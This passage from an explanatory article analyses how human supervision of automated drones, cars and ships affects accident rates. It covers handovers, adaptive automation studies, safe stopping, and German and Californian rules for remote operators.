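The small upgrade reduces failures by a fifth but increases accidents, because the supervisor's performance declines more than the machine's improves. The large upgrade reduces accidents even though it leaves the supervisor useless.

The share of failures that supervisors miss, *m*, cannot exceed 1, so an upgrade can multiply it by at most 1/*m*. An upgrade that makes failures rarer by more than this factor must therefore reduce accidents. If supervisors now miss half the failures, more than halving the failure rate is enough. If they miss only 10%, failures must become more than ten times rarer before the company can be sure of a benefit. Small upgrades are therefore riskiest where people now keep most failures from causing accidents, as airline crews may do.

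This guarantee covers only missed failures. A supervisor who takes over from automation that is working well can cause an accident that would not otherwise have happened, which increases *r*. The guarantee also holds only if accidents do not become more severe, and it applies to the accident rate, not the total number of accidents.

### Leaving the choice of action to a person

A designer can also try to lower *m* directly, for example by letting the software gather and analyse information but leaving the choice of action to the operator. The guidance line in the robot arm experiment was this kind of aid. Wickens calls the trade-off "no free lunch", since a lower degree of automation reduces both the harm when automation fails and the benefit when it works normally. It is still unclear whether the danger begins when software chooses an action or when it carries one out.

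Suppose that leaving the choice to the crew reduces the fraction of missed failures from 50% to 20%. With the numbers above, this prevents 0.15 accidents per 1,000 landings. Total accidents still increase if crews cause more than 0.15 per 1,000 landings by choosing wrongly when the software would have been right.

People also need time to choose. In a crisis, it can take them ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly, according to *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025). The paper draws on published research, accident cases and discussions with experts, and the figure is better read as a warning about slow cases than as an average. A ship with a slowly overheating engine in open water may have ten minutes, but a drone that is losing power probably doesn't, so the drone's software should choose a landing field and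 give the pilot a chance to object.

### Showing what the automation is doing

Wickens is more hopeful about transparency, which he thinks could reduce the harm from failures without reducing the benefit of automation. He uses the term to mean either explaining what the automation is doing and why, or clearly showing the data it is processing, as the side-view display did in the air traffic control experiment.

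*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 US Army experiment in which 24 Army aviators did four tasks at once: keeping a moving target centred, managing fuel, answering radio calls and responding to warning lights. A computer estimated how busy each pilot was from the demands of the tasks. When the estimate was too high, the computer offered to take over a task or took it over without asking. When the estimate was too low, it offered to hand a task back or handed it back without asking.

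In half of the ten-minute sessions, a panel showed the pilots the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the computer would act, and let them adjust its decisions to some extent. In the other half, they saw only the switches for each task. The experimenters also varied who made the switch. In voluntary sessions the computer made a suggestion and the pilot decided, while in forced sessions the pilot had no say. The experimenters occasionally paused the simulation to test what the pilots knew.

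| Average score | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Pilots' rating of workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel increased workload and weakened situation awareness. They recommend hiding such information by default during demanding flying and showing it in training or on request.

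The averages don't support such a clear conclusion. Pilots with the panel understood the situation less well, but they were much better at predicting what would happen next. Pilots rated their workload about the same with or without the panel. The higher workload finding comes from a statistical combination of ten measures, and the one that differed most was multitasking efficiency. Unless the published averages have the wrong sign, pilots multitasked better with the panel.

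The experiment also provides little evidence about *m*, because it did not measure how pilots recovered from an unexpected failure. A panel showing the computer's estimate of the pilot is also quite different from a display of the rudder position on a drone with a failing engine. It therefore makes sense to start with the readings that would reveal an error in the automation, and to add explanations only if operators do better with them in tests, since every extra display takes attention away from another.

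### Automation that changes during the task

The system in the Army experiment used adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between person and machine as conditions change. On the power-line drone, software might point the camera while the pilot talks to air traffic control, then give the task back. Designers hope to relieve overloaded pilots this way while keeping them involved during the rest of the flight.

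*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies of adaptive automation published since 2000. Compared with fixed automation or manual control, adaptive automation improved task performance (Hedges' *g* = 0.35) and trust (*g* = 0.40), and reduced workload (*g* = 0.50). It also improved safety-related measures (*g* = 0.30, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55).

These figures are hard to rely on. Johnson does not list the 35 studies, so nobody can check the selection or repeat the calculation. The method section includes a plan to report statistics on how much the results varied between studies, but the results section contains none. The intervals for performance, safety and workload all have exactly the same width, which is surprising because different sets of studies measured these outcomes.

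Johnson combines fixed automation and manual control in the comparison group, so some of the benefit may come from having automation at all rather than from changing it during the task. Laboratory studies seldom have accidents to count, so the safety figure mostly reflects situation awareness and responses to staged failures. This makes it weak evidence that adaptive automation makes real failures easier to handle.

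Which tasks the software takes over may matter as much as when it takes them over. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) applied adaptive automation to one stage of a simulated air traffic task at a time. Students adapted better when the automation gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed information or made decisions. This suggests that a drone's software could take over the camera and hand it back fairly safely, but should not repeatedly start and stop diagnosing faults.

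What triggers the automation also matters. Johnson describes experiments in which automation that stepped in after poor performance sometimes left people more tired and anxious than automation that responded to events. Johnson also reports that systems triggered by the operator's state, such as high workload, gave the largest benefits, but provides no figures for this comparison.

Adaptive automation also adds handovers. If one handover in 10,000 causes an accident and the software adds five handovers per flight, those handovers cause 0.5 extra accidents per 1,000 flights, twice the 0.25 in the landing example. A company should therefore limit handovers, especially close to the ground.

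### Practising failures and manual work

There is little direct evidence on how well regular practice, the obvious remedy for fading skills, works alongside adaptive automation. Only two of Johnson's 35 studies tested people's manual performance afterwards. One found no significant difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation. None of the 35 measured whether people kept their skills over the long term.

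Manual practice on real vehicles also adds accident risk. If the drone company has its pilots land by hand one time in ten, and one in 1,000 manual landings ends in an accident, practice adds 0.1 accidents per 1,000 landings overall. The total would then stay below 0.25 only if pilots missed less than a third of the automation's failures, instead of half. Practice might improve their performance that much, but the company can't assume it will.

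A simulator avoids this risk, and remote operators have an advantage over airline pilots here. They already work from screens, so a simulator can reproduce nearly everything they see in normal work. A company could run a short exercise at the same ground station between flights.

The exercises should cover more than manual control, which was not the main weakness of the airline pilots Casner and colleagues tested. Drone crews should also practise working out where the aircraft is and which reading is wrong. The fault should be different each time so that crews learn general strategies, as Bainbridge advised. Some exercises should contain no fault, or crews will learn to expect one whenever they enter the simulator.

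### Handing over control

Delaying a handover until the throttle lever matches the engine might have prevented the Reaper crashes in Japan and Africa, but it would be dangerous if the aircraft needed a pilot at once. A better design would hold the engine at its present power until the pilot moves the lever to match, and give a clear warning in the meantime. Control engineers call this bumpless transfer. A pilot who needs different power immediately should be able to override the hold with a deliberate action.

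This would probably do more than another checklist item, since the crew in Africa already had a checklist that covered the lever. The ranking of safety measures that Johnsen and Park use supports this. Removing a hazard comes first, then replacing it with something safer, then engineering controls such as alarms and displays. Procedures and training rank below all of these.

The Army experiment gives some support for letting people decide when to hand over a task. Pilots understood the situation better in sessions where they made that decision, whether or not they had the panel. But one question used to measure understanding was which tasks had been automated in the last round, and pilots who had operated the switches could remember this more easily. The same pilots did worse on questions about what the screen was currently showing.

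Vogl and colleagues also found that pilots in voluntary sessions spent less time looking at the fuel task while it was automated. They interpret this as better-calibrated trust, but it could also be complacency, because the automation was designed to score only about 80% on that task.

Asking the operator for consent takes time and attention, and it fails if the operator is overloaded, absent or cut off. When a drone loses its radio link, for example, its automation has to take control without consent. In these cases, a clear message about what the automation has changed is the useful safeguard, because it lets the crew match those changes before they regain control.

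### Staffing for the worst hour

The estimate of *m* should come from the worst hour, not an average one, because a supervisor who rescues nearly every vehicle on a quiet day may reach very few when they all need help at the same time.

Suppose 1,000 cars stop in a blackout and each needs a 30-second answer. To answer them all within two minutes, a company would need 250 assistants, compared with the about 70 Waymo had on duty in early 2026. On an ordinary day, the extra 180 would have almost nothing to do. It would be cheaper to train other employees as a reserve, stop sending out cars at the first sign of trouble, and change the software so that a blackout doesn't produce 1,000 questions.

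The same reasoning applies to industrial control rooms. Johnsen and Park cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery as an accident in which operators faced many alarms and a high workload. They recommend working out in advance what each task requires and when, and checking for boredom in quiet periods as well as overload in busy ones. A company could write out a bad hour minute by minute and see whether anyone has to do two urgent things at once.

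### Stopping safely without a quick rescue

The most effective way to deal with unreliable supervisors may be to give them more time to respond. If a driverless delivery van can stop safely by itself after a fault, it doesn't matter much whether a person responds in ten seconds or ten minutes.

Let *c* be the fraction of failures after which the van can stop by itself, and *s* the chance that such a stop causes an accident. The accident rate is then

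*q* × [(1 − *c*) × *m* + *c* × *s*].

With the figures from the landing example applied per 1,000 trips, *q* and *m* are both 0.5. If the van can stop by itself after 90% of failures and one stop in 50 causes an accident, the accident rate falls from 0.25 to about 0.03 per 1,000 trips. Stopping is better than waiting for a supervisor whenever *s* is smaller than *m*.

But a van that stops readily may also stop when nothing is wrong. Ten needless stops per 1,000 trips would cause another 0.2 accidents, which would cancel nearly all of the benefit. Designers therefore have to count false alarms as well as real failures when they decide how readily a vehicle should stop.

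Stopping can also be dangerous. During the San Francisco blackout, stationary Waymo cars held up an ambulance and fire crews. A van that stops on a railway crossing or in a burning tunnel puts itself in more danger, and a ship without power can drift onto rocks. The Navy's Fire Scout helicopter shut down its engine in mid-air, which is normally done at the end of a flight.

The right response to a fault depends on where the vehicle is. A car might need to creep across a junction before stopping, and a ship might need to hold its position against the wind. These manoeuvres need sensors, power and software that still work after the fault, which adds to the cost. If engineers can't provide them, the company should either have a person who can respond in time or keep the vehicle away from places where it cannot safely stop.

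### Rules for remote operators

Germany has had specific rules for remote driving since 1 December 2025. The transport ministry's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, 2025) covers cars, buses and lorries driven by a person outside the vehicle. The ordinance expires at the end of November 2030.

Remote drivers must be at least 21, have held the right licence for three years without a break, and work from Germany. They may drive only one vehicle at a time. The vehicle's keeper (usually the company that runs it) must have enough qualified drivers and train them in taking over and returning control, transmission delay, workload and situation awareness. The keeper must also check drivers' proficiency regularly, for example by recording trips or testing drivers in a simulator, but the ordinance sets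 no interval for these checks.

The ordinance also limits delay. The time for a picture to reach the driver's screen plus the time for a command to reach the vehicle should not exceed 0.2 seconds. If the total delay *t* is longer, the control station must warn the driver and display a lower speed,

*v* × 0.2 / *t*,

where *v* is the speed when the delay exceeded the limit. At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.25 seconds lowers the speed to 40 km/h. The vehicle then travels no further during the delay than it would have at the original speed and the permitted delay, about 2.8 metres. This doesn't allow for the driver's own reaction time. A driver who takes one second to react at 50 km/h adds another 14 metres, so the station must also display the full stopping distance.

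When something goes wrong, either the driver or the vehicle itself can bring the vehicle to a "risk-minimal" state, meaning stopped in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. The definition accounts for traffic and danger to other people, so stopping in the nearest lane may not be enough.

GDV, the association of German insurers, criticised the draft ordinance for saying very little about the control station's interface and ergonomics, even though aviation has decades of experience with remote control. The objection is serious if much of the Predator's trouble came from its control station. The final ordinance requires keepers to fund an independent study of the effects on road safety and on remote drivers, with a final report due 36 months after the vehicle is registered.

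California's newer rules cover remote assistance as well as remote driving, and they set licensing and training standards for remote staff. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced them in April, although some take effect later. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, whereas one San Francisco official waited 53 minutes during the blackout. When emergency officials close off an area, companies have two minutes to direct their vehicles to leave it.

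Companies must also report immobilised vehicles. Police can now cite a company when its car breaks a traffic law (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). These citations could produce better records of violations such as passing a stopped school bus.

Rules for ships are still largely written for crews on board. The STCW convention, which sets standards for training and watchkeeping, applies to seafarers on board seagoing ships, so its wording does not cover an operator ashore. The International Maritime Organization has been working on a separate code for autonomous and remotely operated ships. The 1972 collision regulations require every vessel to keep a proper look-out by sight and hearing, which a shore control centre would have to do through cameras and microphones. The look-out rule does not limit how many ships one person may watch.
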